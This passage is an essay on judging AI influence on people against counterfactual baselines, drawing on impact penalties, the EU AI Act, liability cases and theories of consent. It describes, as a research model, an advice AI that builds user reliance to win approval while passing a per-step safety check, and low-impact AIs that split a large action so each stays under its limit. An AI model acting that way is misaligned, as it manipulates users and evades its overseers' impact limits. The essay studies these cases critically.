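One could instead measure how many letters Lena can write without help. The initial inaction baseline then gives a sensible answer, as long as no other assistant would have taken this one's place. The assistant has lowered her ability from 10 letters to 6, an impact of 4, and can reduce that impact by retraining her. But the stepwise baseline penalizes retraining if her skill would not recover by itself and the penalty counts gains as well as losses. It also divides the original harm by day. A loss of 4 letters spread evenly over a year is about 0.01 letters per day of help, which could easily fall below a limit on daily impact.

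Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves a related result about an AI that can only give advice. Let εₜ be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. No single message can shift behaviour at that step by more than the current εₜ, so a safety check that sets the limit at εₜ never fails, even while εₜ itself grows.

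In Oberman's example, the AI earns the user's approval and can give up a little now to build reliance, which brings more approval later. Each message that builds reliance closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Reliance does not fade, and the AI values each round at 95% of the one before. If the relationship has no end, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI should build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice. If a reset wipes out the reliance every 15 rounds, the AI never gains by building it, but it does gain if the reset comes every 16 rounds. The model is deliberately simple, so these numbers are not estimates for real chatbots. Oberman also notes that a reset would not restore skills the person has lost, such as Lena's.

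### Many agents, each within its limit

Small effects can also add up across systems. Suppose 30 AI systems each lower Lena's opinion of her trade union by half a point on a 100-point scale, and a regulator lets each system move it by up to 1 point. Every system complies, and her opinion falls by 15 points. When one company measures its own impact, its inaction baseline includes the other 29 systems, which would have lowered her opinion by 14.5 points anyway. The company correctly reports half a point, and nobody measures the full 15-point drop. If the systems were redundant, like the five assistants that advised Noor, each company could even report zero.

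Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using this effect on purpose in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. So they imagine two AIs, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each has to keep its impact low only on the assumption that the other is switched off, and its coordinate would then do almost nothing. Both therefore give the right coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid. The same reasoning would let two systems cause a disaster together while each stayed within its limit. They add that the scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

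### Dividing the blame for a joint side effect

One remedy is to measure the joint effect first and then divide it among the agents. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf causes no problem, but several at once block human workers.

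Each robot first plans its own task as if the others did not matter. A central monitor then looks at all the plans together and calculates a joint penalty R for the blocked corridor. For each robot i, it works out the lowest penalty Rᵢ that was possible if only that robot had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. The robot's share of the blame is

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, where bᵢ = ½(R_max + R − Rᵢ),

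R_max is the largest possible joint penalty. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, the robots plan again, each with its own share as a penalty, while still putting their tasks first.

Suppose the joint penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. Robot A has a large shelf and could have reduced the penalty to 2 by taking a small one, while robot B has a small shelf and could not have reduced it. Then b is 7 for A and 5 for B, so A gets 3.5 of the blame and B gets 2.5. A rightly gets more blame than B, but B's share seems high for a robot that could not have reduced the penalty. This happens because R_max is included in every robot's score.

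The method reduced side effects in tests. Two real robots ran a course where they could not avoid side effects entirely. They spent about 40% of their time in harmful states when they ignored side effects, and about 10% with a version of the method that also learned to predict blame in new situations. A simpler method of dividing the penalty only lowered the figure to 39%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran simulations with up to 100 robots, a scale at which they think Shapley values require too much computation.

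The method assumes that the monitor knows every robot's plan and how bad each combination would be, and that the robots accept their penalties and change their plans accordingly. It also assumes that the robots' tasks don't depend on one another and that each robot does little or no harm alone.

Research on teams of language-model agents relies on similar conditions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the difference between the team's result with it and without it, while the others stay fixed. That requires a shared score and permission to rerun the team with a member missing. Even complete records may not be enough to identify which agent was at fault. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites a finding that automated methods identify the decisive mistake in only about a third of a team's failed runs.

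A shared penalty can also make agents less helpful to one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for other teams, and some of these favours harmed a third team that wasn't there. In situations designed to tempt the agents into harmful favours, a penalty for such harm reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

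Rival companies' systems meet few of these conditions. The companies that run Lena's feed, search engine and assistant do not share their logs, and each would benefit from shifting blame to the others. None of them can make a competitor retrain its model. A regulator with the power to demand records and impose penalties could act as the monitor, and this looks feasible for some physical harms. If delivery robots from three companies block a pavement, city officials can see the blockage, know what a clear pavement looks like, and could divide a fine with a formula like the one above.

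Lena's opinion of her union is a much harder case. Before dividing the 15 points among the 30 systems, someone has to establish that the systems together lowered her opinion by that much. That means estimating what she would think if none of the 30 had reached her. The blame formula can't provide that estimate because it takes the joint effect as given.

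## The legal test of a decision people would not otherwise have taken

If a regulator in the European Union wanted to protect Lena, the closest law would be Article 5(1)(a) of the 2024 AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban depends on a counterfactual, because it covers techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".

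The first draft of the law, from 2021, did not include this clause, which the European Parliament added in June 2023. Parliament's amendments also extended the ban on subliminal techniques to cover manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### The elements of the ban

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed account of what the clause means. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the clause.

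For the ban to apply, the AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes by too fast to notice. The Commission gives background sounds that make users anxious as an example of purposeful manipulation. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a chatbot may pick up such techniques from its training data or from being rewarded for human approval. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users about them and built in safeguards.

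The technique must also aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect. Behaviour is materially distorted when the technique substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to decide differently.

Finally, the changed behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot may change their behaviour a great deal, but the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it, so the ban does not apply. The harm requirement deals with part of a problem from Dana's case, where the chatbot changed her vote only by correcting a false rumour.

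### How much proof of causation

The European Commission asks for a "plausible/reasonably likely" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have happened yet, as long as they are likely, judging by scientific knowledge and what is known about how the system affects people in real life. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise hard without rest or water. The ban applies before anyone falls ill if the company can expect some users to exercise this way when they otherwise would not have, and to suffer something like a heart attack.

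This replaces a question about one person's past with a forecast about many users, which a randomized trial can help to make. It also covers some deception that had no effect on a particular person. If a chatbot lies to someone who had already made up her mind, the same lie may still be likely to mislead and seriously harm other users.

But the standard is loose. The Commission sometimes writes that a technique need only be "capable" of distorting behaviour, and almost any persuasive message is capable of changing somebody's decision. The requirements of substantial impairment and significant harm therefore have to exclude most cases. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, and a court could reasonably demand more than plausibility from a clause containing the word "causing".

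Companies don't have to answer for outside factors that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression after events in her private life. It is less clear whether this exclusion also covers other companies' AI systems. A company can't control those systems, but their influence becomes harder to call unforeseeable as more people use several assistants at once.

### One recommendation, three comparisons

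Suppose Marta has savings of €40,000. Her bank's chatbot recommends a speculative property fund and adds, falsely, that the fund has never lost money. She invests everything and loses €30,000. Assume that the false claim is a deceptive technique and that the loss is significant harm. Whether she would "otherwise" have invested could mean whether she would have invested in a world without AI, with the same chatbot but without the false claim, or with whatever information she would have found if she hadn't asked this chatbot.

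The verdicts depend on what Marta is like and on who else is around to advise her.

| | No AI at all | Same chatbot, no false claim | Information she would otherwise have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta is cautious, and an AI search summary repeats the false claim | Keeps her savings: test met | Hears about past losses and declines: test met | Believes the summary and invests: test not met |
| Marta likes risk but had never heard of the fund | Keeps her savings: test met | Hears about past losses and invests anyway: test not met | Never comes across the fund: test met |
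| Marta's cousin sells the fund, and an AI search summary warns against it | Buys from her cousin: test not met | Hears about past losses and declines: test met | Reads the warning and declines: test met |

Each comparison finds the test met for two of the three Martas, and it is a different two each time.

The wording of Article 5 best supports a counterfactual that removes only the false claim. The technique must impair people's ability to decide, and that impairment must cause the decision, so the counterfactual must change the technique. The European Commission also asks for a causal link to the technique, not to the AI system as a whole.

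The other two comparisons give results that are hard to defend. Under a comparison with a world without AI, the chatbot's lie would be blamed for the risk-loving Marta's investment, although she would have made the same investment on honest advice. That conflicts with the Commission's view that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Under a comparison with other available information, a lie would be excused because other systems spread it too, so the most common deceptions would be the hardest to prosecute. The Commission defines an informed decision by the information a person needs, including the options and their risks, rather than by what she would probably have found.

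The Commission is not consistent about the comparison, though. In one passage it asks what people would have done if nobody had used the technique on them, which matches the second column of verdicts. In another, on deceptive chatbots, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system" or the deceptive content. Elsewhere it describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". This last comparison keeps the technique and adds awareness of it. It can't be the general test, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, where awareness would change nothing.

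Removing only the technique is also more practical, because the bank could run the chatbot with and without the claim and compare what customers choose, ideally with imaginary money. The honest version is then the reference policy, so nobody has to reconstruct a world without AI.

The comparison works less well when there is no single sentence to delete. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it. Without those cues, the app might be a blander companion or a different product altogether, and someone has to choose which of these to use in the comparison. The comparison also fails if three other assistants have told Marta the same lie and she would have believed any of them, as with Noor's five assistants.

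### The average consumer with an assistant

Most of the counterfactual clause comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines material distortion in nearly the same words, except that the decision must be "transactional", such as whether to buy something. Under the directive, an authority asks whether a practice is likely to change the decision of an average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It does not have to prove that the practice changed any real person's decision. The European Commission adapts the average-consumer test to the AI Act by asking about the average individual in the group that a system targets.

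Judges decide how the average consumer would typically react. They can use behavioural research to help, but the test is not a statistical one. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

If most consumers come to use AI, this standard could move in either direction. A court might decide that a reasonably careful person now checks a seller's claims with an assistant. Suppose the claim about the fund raises the share of people who invest by 30 percentage points among those who don't check and by 5 points among those who do. If one person in five checks, the average effect is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points. If four in five check, it is 10 points. The lie is just as dangerous to people without an assistant, but a court that assumes the typical consumer checks may no longer consider it likely to mislead.

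Alternatively, a court could find that people who are used to good advice from AI have stopped checking what it tells them. *Compass Banca* would allow this finding. The typical consumer would then be easier to mislead, and the law would protect her more.

In both cases AI has already shaped the person used as the benchmark. If every shopping assistant hurried its users, hasty buying would become typical, and one more that did so would seem to change little. The word "reasonably" helps somewhat, because it lets a judge consider how informed people ought to be able to be, not just how informed they are. But the judge then has to set that standard, because consumer behaviour alone can't provide it.

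The Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals instead when manipulation is highly personalized. Chatbots adapt to each user, so this exception could become common, and authorities would again have to ask what one particular person would otherwise have done.

Consumer law already avoids the comparison for some practices. The directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in every member state (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal would ban "dark patterns", design tricks such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. It also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal,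 *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). If Marta's agent buys the fund while she is asleep, it is hard to say which of her decisions the seller distorted. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough where agents are involved. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

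### Preferences as well as behaviour

Matija Franklin and co-authors proposed in 2023 that the AI Act should cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since the two shape each other. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The Commission's account of impaired decision-making goes a little way towards the proposal, because it includes interference with how people form opinions and beliefs.

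The proposal addresses a gap. Suppose a feed spends a year giving Marta a taste for gambling, and she then bets her savings with full knowledge of the odds. When she bets, her decision is informed and matches what she wants, so an authority that looks only at that moment would find nothing wrong.

But if the law covered preferences, courts would also have to deal with the problems of natural preference change, including what to do if Marta, like Bob after his conversion, is content with her new tastes. A workable compromise might be to treat the year of feeding as the technique and still require a harmful decision at the end, which the present wording arguably allows.

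### Enforcement and amendments up to December 2026

National authorities do most of the enforcing, and many were slow to start. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a parliamentary briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for AI enforcement by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the rules' first enforcement test, which suggests that the manipulation ban had not yet had a serious test.

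A 2026 amendment added two bans alongside it, which took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Judging by the provisions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), neither ban requires proof that anyone made a different decision. For adults, the main question is whether the person pictured consented.

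The new rules include one comparison, which applies to edited intimate pictures. Editing such a picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person nor changes the nature of a sexual activity. An investigator can check this by comparing the edited picture with the original, but no similar baseline exists for Marta's decision.

### When several causes overlap

Whether someone like Marta gets her money back depends on liability law, not the AI Act. Courts applying liability law have long had to deal with overlapping causes.

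The usual starting point is the but-for test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not if the defendant had never existed. In an English case from 1968, a hospital doctor failed to examine a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, but he would have died even with proper treatment, so the hospital was not liable. For an app, the comparison is with the same app with a reasonable design, which resembles the comparison that Article 5 best supports.

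Courts relax the but-for test when it would leave no one liable. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, many American courts hold the person who started one of them liable. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning a more than remote or trivial factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. It need not be the only cause. But the but-for test still usually applies, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when several causes were each enough to produce the harm alone, as with the fires.

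British courts sometimes ask whether a defendant's fault made a "material contribution" to the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. He couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords found the employer liable anyway, because that dust had made a more than negligible contribution to the disease.

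The material contribution approach suits harms that build up with exposure. If two feeds each supplied half of the hours that made a teenager ill, the operators of both could be liable, even if neither feed was decisive. If thirty systems each supplied a thirtieth, the judge would have to decide whether about 3% is negligible. The claimant still has to show that the hours caused the illness, because this approach does not presume it.

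### The 2026 social media trials

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico. She claimed that the companies had designed their services to be addictive and that this had damaged her mental health. The damages in Los Angeles came to $6 million.

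Under California's rule, the plaintiff did not have to show that the platforms were the only cause, or even the main one. Meta blamed her difficult home life, in effect making the counterfactual argument that she would have struggled in much the same way without the platforms' conduct. The jury rejected it as a complete answer. The platforms' designs could be a substantial factor in her illness even if her home life also contributed.

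In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By July both companies were appealing (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026), so the outcome is not final.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts depend on a view of social media addiction that experts reject. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers recast editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The scientific objection matters because a jury can't sensibly find that a design harmed one person if such designs harm nobody. But a small average effect on teenagers would not settle the plaintiff's case, and the verdict is not evidence about teenagers in general. The jurors had to judge from one person's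 history what her life would have been like with differently designed apps.

In New Mexico, by contrast, the state's attorney general sued Meta under a consumer-protection law, so the case did not depend on tracing one person's illness to the company's design.

Lawsuits over chatbots raise the same causal question. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide what role the chatbot had played. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, OpenAI responded by denying that ChatGPT had caused his death and pointing to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Under the substantial-factor rule, those earlier thoughts would not by themselves clear the company. Jurors would have to consider whether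 he would have died when he did if the chatbot had responded with reasonable care.

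## Consent when doing without AI is not a practical option

A company whose AI has changed someone can defend itself by saying that the person agreed to it. Suppose the insurance company where Lena answers complaints adds a coach to her AI assistant. The coach watches how she works and tries to change it through praise, reminders and suggested wording. Complaints now reach the staff only through the assistant. The company asks everyone who uses the assistant to sign a consent form, and Lena signs it.

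A person's consent is valid only if they knew what they were agreeing to, agreed voluntarily and were competent to decide. Each condition depends on a counterfactual. The first depends on whether they would have agreed if the company had told them everything that mattered, and the second on whether they could have refused without serious loss. The third depends on whether the judgement was their own, or whether they would have judged differently if AI had not already influenced how they think.

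The question about information is the easiest because it can be answered by comparing two consent forms, without an AI-free world. The company could give a random half of its staff a short form and the other half a full one. If 80% sign the short form and 50% sign the full one, then at least 30% of the staff would sign the short form but refuse the full one. The trial can't show whether Lena is among them. A bigger difficulty is that the full form would have to explain how the coach changes people, which the company may not know.

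Companies also leave out things they do know. In 2015, Facebook's registration page promised that the service "is and remains free". In a non-binding opinion in November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that a service is not free if people must hand over personal data for commercial use, according to the court's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026).

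### Threats, offers and what normally happens

"Sign or lose your job" sounds like a threat, while "sign and the job is yours" sounds like an offer. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. In a 1969 article, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked what "worse" and "better" should be measured against.

In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener explains that Nozick distinguished two baselines for telling threats from offers. The statistical baseline is what people would normally expect to happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat under both, since people normally expect not to be shot and are entitled not to be. In Nozick's best-known example, the two baselines lead to different results. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning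 says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, who should not be beaten or enslaved at all. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

Under the statistical baseline, whether Lena's employer is threatening her depends on how common such coaches are. In the first year, most people in her trade keep their jobs without one. "Sign or leave" would make her worse off than she could normally expect, so it is a threat. If every insurer requires a coach ten years later, anyone who refuses can expect to leave the trade. "Sign or leave" would then make her no worse off than normal, so it would count as ordinary terms of employment, even though refusing would harm Lena at least as much as before.

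People who use the statistical baseline can also see threats where there are none. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) recounts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were, but is only making them a poorer offer. The same is true of an AI company that doubles its subscription price.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory relies on the moral baseline instead. A proposal is coercive only if carrying it out would wrong the person, and only if she is morally entitled to give in. An employer may legitimately say "do your job or I will fire you" but not "sleep with me or I will fire you." On this view, Lena's employer may insist that she draft letters with a particular tool, because employers can generally choose their staff's tools. But suppose the coach also tries to influence her opinion of her trade union. Her employer has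 no right to make her job depend on accepting that, and losing her income is serious enough to justify giving in. Her consent is then coerced, even if every other insurer does the same.

Critics object that this makes coercion useless as an explanation. If we have to know what the employer owes Lena before we can say he coerced her, we can't explain what he did wrong by calling it coercion. They also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce a gunman legitimately. But Kiener notes that these critics often admit they can't directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself allowed several baselines and chose among them by what was at issue. For consent, the moral baseline seems the better choice, because a practice doesn't become acceptable merely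 by becoming normal.

The same reasoning applies to services. Suppose a doctor's surgery takes bookings only through an AI agent that builds a profile of each patient. The lecture handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) describes a similar case from Wertheimer, in which someone will rescue a drowning man only for ten thousand dollars. The man is better off than if he drowned, but worse off than if his rescuer did what morality requires. If the surgery owes its patients care, it makes the same kind of proposal when it demands a profile in return for that care. By contrast, a new photo editor that works only through AI takes nothing from people who choose not to use it.

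It may also matter who removed the alternatives. David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can coerce if the person making it has kept the other party from something better. The surgery would do this if it disconnected its telephone to push patients towards the agent. But every surgery might instead have given up its telephone because most patients had stopped calling. Almost all theorists hold that only people can coerce, not circumstances, so in their view nobody would have coerced the last patient who wants to call. Like the students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did, she can have no real way out even though nobody has threatened her.

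### "Freely given" consent in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given", which means that people must be able to refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Some large social media platforms ask users either to accept tracking for personalised advertising or to pay a fee. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) that a platform offering only these two choices will in most cases not obtain valid consent.

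The board's test has four parts, and a company must satisfy all of them. The board considers whether refusing would harm the user, whether the company has much more power than she does, whether the service demands consent to data use that it doesn't need, and whether she can agree to one purpose without agreeing to others. Losing access to a platform can harm users if their friends are hard to reach elsewhere, or if parents use it to learn about their children's activities. The board therefore urges platforms to consider offering a free version without behavioural advertising, as a third option besides consenting or paying. This version could carry advertisements based on topics that users choose. The board also says that children should not be given the choice between consenting and paying, which is the closest the opinion comes to a rule about who is competent to consent.

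The EDPB compares Facebook with an "equivalent alternative" from the same company, not with life without Facebook. The alternative may differ from the original service only as far as the missing data makes necessary. It is a reference policy that a company can build. It also solves Lena's problem better than an AI-free world would, because she could refuse the coach and still use the assistant.

The GDPR would give Lena only limited help in getting that alternative. Where one side clearly has more power, the board accepts consent only in exceptional circumstances and only if refusing has no adverse consequences. An employer who dismisses people for refusing can't meet that standard, but might have a legal ground other than consent for using Lena's data. The GDPR also governs the use of her data and doesn't directly address whether she agreed to have her attitudes changed.

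Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's opinion, lost, and appealed in July 2025, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). In a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, the European Commission found in April 2025 that Meta had not given users a proper choice. The Commission (2025) later announced that from January 2026 Meta would offer a version that uses less personal data and shows less personalised advertising. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argued in March that the new version still did not secure free consent, partly because of its wording and design. The EDPB (2026) plans to issue wider guidelines on consent or payment in 2026–2027.

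### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, goes further for feeds. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to provide, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. Users can then refuse a profiled feed without leaving the platform.

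An opt-out is of little use if it keeps resetting. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened the apps or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the unprofiled feed easy to find. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the judges rejected the idea that users choose to be profiled again by moving to another part of the app. They held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

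Meta made the changes for most Dutch users in January 2026. On appeal, it no longer contested that it had broken the law, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, 2026).

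The Amsterdam Court of Appeal left open how much a user may lose by refusing a profiled feed. Bits of Freedom had complained that choosing the unprofiled feed removed essential functions from the apps, but the court did not rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it. Users would still lose a lot by refusing if the alternative were easy to find but much worse to use.

Regulators have since adopted similar principles for the whole EU. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), completed in September, the EDPB says that platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling, and stop collecting data to profile them while the non-profiling option is on. Repeated requests for consent to cookies, the small files that let websites track visitors, are a related problem. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees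 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU governments agreed in October on a negotiating text that would make a website wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The European Parliament had not yet taken a position.

Fabbri asks whether people will use greater control over their feeds once they have it. If few do, the rest may really prefer the profiled feed, or they may have grown used to it.

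### Preferences that fit what is available

Jon Elster studied this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such a preference adaptive, because the fox has stopped wanting what he can't have and hasn't noticed the change. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want. Someone who trains herself to enjoy a cheap hobby because she can't afford an expensive one knows what she is doing and why.

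Suppose Lena says after a year that she no longer wants to write letters without help. She may have learned that she finds drafting dull, or she may have adapted to a job in which nobody drafts alone. Elster suggested that we can tell the two apart when the missing option returns, because a learned preference should survive, while an adaptive one will often reverse. The company could offer Lena a month of writing her own letters and see what she wants then.

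The test is harder to interpret when the person has lost a skill, as Lena has. She might hate the month because she is out of practice, even though she would have enjoyed the work if she had never stopped. If the whole trade works through assistants, the company may not be able to offer her the month.

### Judging a preference by its history

The philosopher John Christman proposed a different test in the early 1990s. On his historical account of autonomy, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist the way it formed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. To apply the test, one can show her how the preference formed and ask whether she rejects that process. Christman added that her reflection must be reasonably rational and free of influences that prevent self-examination. Otherwise a preference produced by manipulation could pass the test if the manipulator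 was thorough enough to make his victim approve of the manipulation.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a related view from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Telling a person openly about the influence would fix that problem, but it would not settle whether her reaction to the explanation was her own.

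Suppose Lena used to lie awake thinking about customers' troubles. Over the year, the coach praised her brisk letters and offered ready-made phrases of sympathy. She now cares less about the customers and sleeps well. When the company shows her a full record of what the coach did, she says she is glad, so her new attitude appears to be her own.

But Lena used the assistant to summarise the record and think it over. Her approval counts only if that reflection was free of distorting influence. To check, she would have to reflect on how she reflected, and if she uses the assistant again, the second reflection needs checking too. The checking ends only with a reflection that no AI has influenced, or with one that we accept without a further check. If AI has shaped her habits of thought for years, closing the app for the evening does not make her reflection free of its influence.

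One can reply that outside influences have shaped everyone's judgement. Lena's concern for strangers, for example, perhaps came from a mother who knew every customer in her village shop by name. Parents, schools and religions shape the standards by which people later judge their upbringing, and if that disqualified a judgement, no one would ever have consented to anything.

This reply is right that we should not require an AI-free judge. Christman allows a person's reflection to have causes, as long as she can still question what influenced her. But this doesn't show that the coach's influence is acceptable. Unlike Lena's mother, the coach can try out a thousand phrasings on thousands of people and keep those that win their approval. Lena could also question her mother's views with the help of a teacher or a friend, whereas the assistant now both changes her attitude and helps her review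 the change. We already distrust the approval of people raised in a closed sect for a similar reason. A colleague or a doctor with no stake in the coach could give her a more independent check, though that person may well use an assistant too.

### Asking before, asking after, or both

If no reflection is beyond doubt, it may help to ask Lena at different times. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose asking people in advance about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to like them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, so someone may welcome a new taste she acquires by learning but resent the same taste if an advertiser gave it to her. Ashton and Franklin argue that earlier methods,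 such as penalising departures from what a random feed would produce, miss this difference because some people want the change.

One proposal is that a system should tell people how a recommendation would change their preferences and ask for permission first. Few companies could make the forecast this requires. Film ratings are a more modest model, since they warn viewers about what a film contains without predicting its effect on them.

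Suppose the company had asked Lena in January, before the coach started, and she had said that it could make her faster and calmer, but that she did not want to care less about the customers. In December she does care less, and she is glad that she does.

If Lena's January answer decides, the coach has done something she refused. The main advantage of that answer is that she gave it before the coach could influence it. But in January she had slept badly for years and did not know what it would be like to leave the customers' troubles at work. Holding her to that answer would disregard anything she might learn later. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin note that a serious illness can change them. They also concede that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain permission legitimately. Lena had also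 already used the assistant for a year by January, so her judgment then was not AI-free.

The December answer draws on experience, but the coach helped to produce it. A rule that relies only on later approval rewards any change that also makes the person approve of it, as when a feed turns Bob into a contented believer in conspiracies. Asking later is also too late to prevent a change that the person regrets.

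We could ask what Lena would think under ideal conditions, with full information and plenty of time, but Franklin and colleagues point out that people also disagree about which conditions bring out their true preferences. Some trust their calm reflections, while others think they are most themselves when they feel strong emotion. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Lena's January answer was a passing thought about how a kind person ought to feel, it deserves less weight than if she had built her life around it.

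Requiring both answers is the safest rule against manipulation. The coach would have to stay within what Lena allowed in January and still have her approval in December. The coaching that made her care less fails this test, so the company would have to stop it. The rule can also block good changes, including some that nobody can appreciate before living through them. The objective that gave every version of Bob a veto has much the same strength and weakness. This drawback seems acceptable for an employer's coach, since the employer benefits from the change and Lena can still look for calm elsewhere. The rule would be too strict for a therapist she had chosen because she wanted to become someone different.

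The company can also make the two answers less likely to conflict. It could ask for permission one month at a time, switch the coach off for a week before each new request, and have someone outside the company show Lena what the coach had done. A week is probably too short to undo a change in attitude, but at least the coach wouldn't be talking to her while she judges it. None of this works unless she can say no and keep her job, so the company must first offer an assistant without the coach.

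## Experiments whose control groups already use AI

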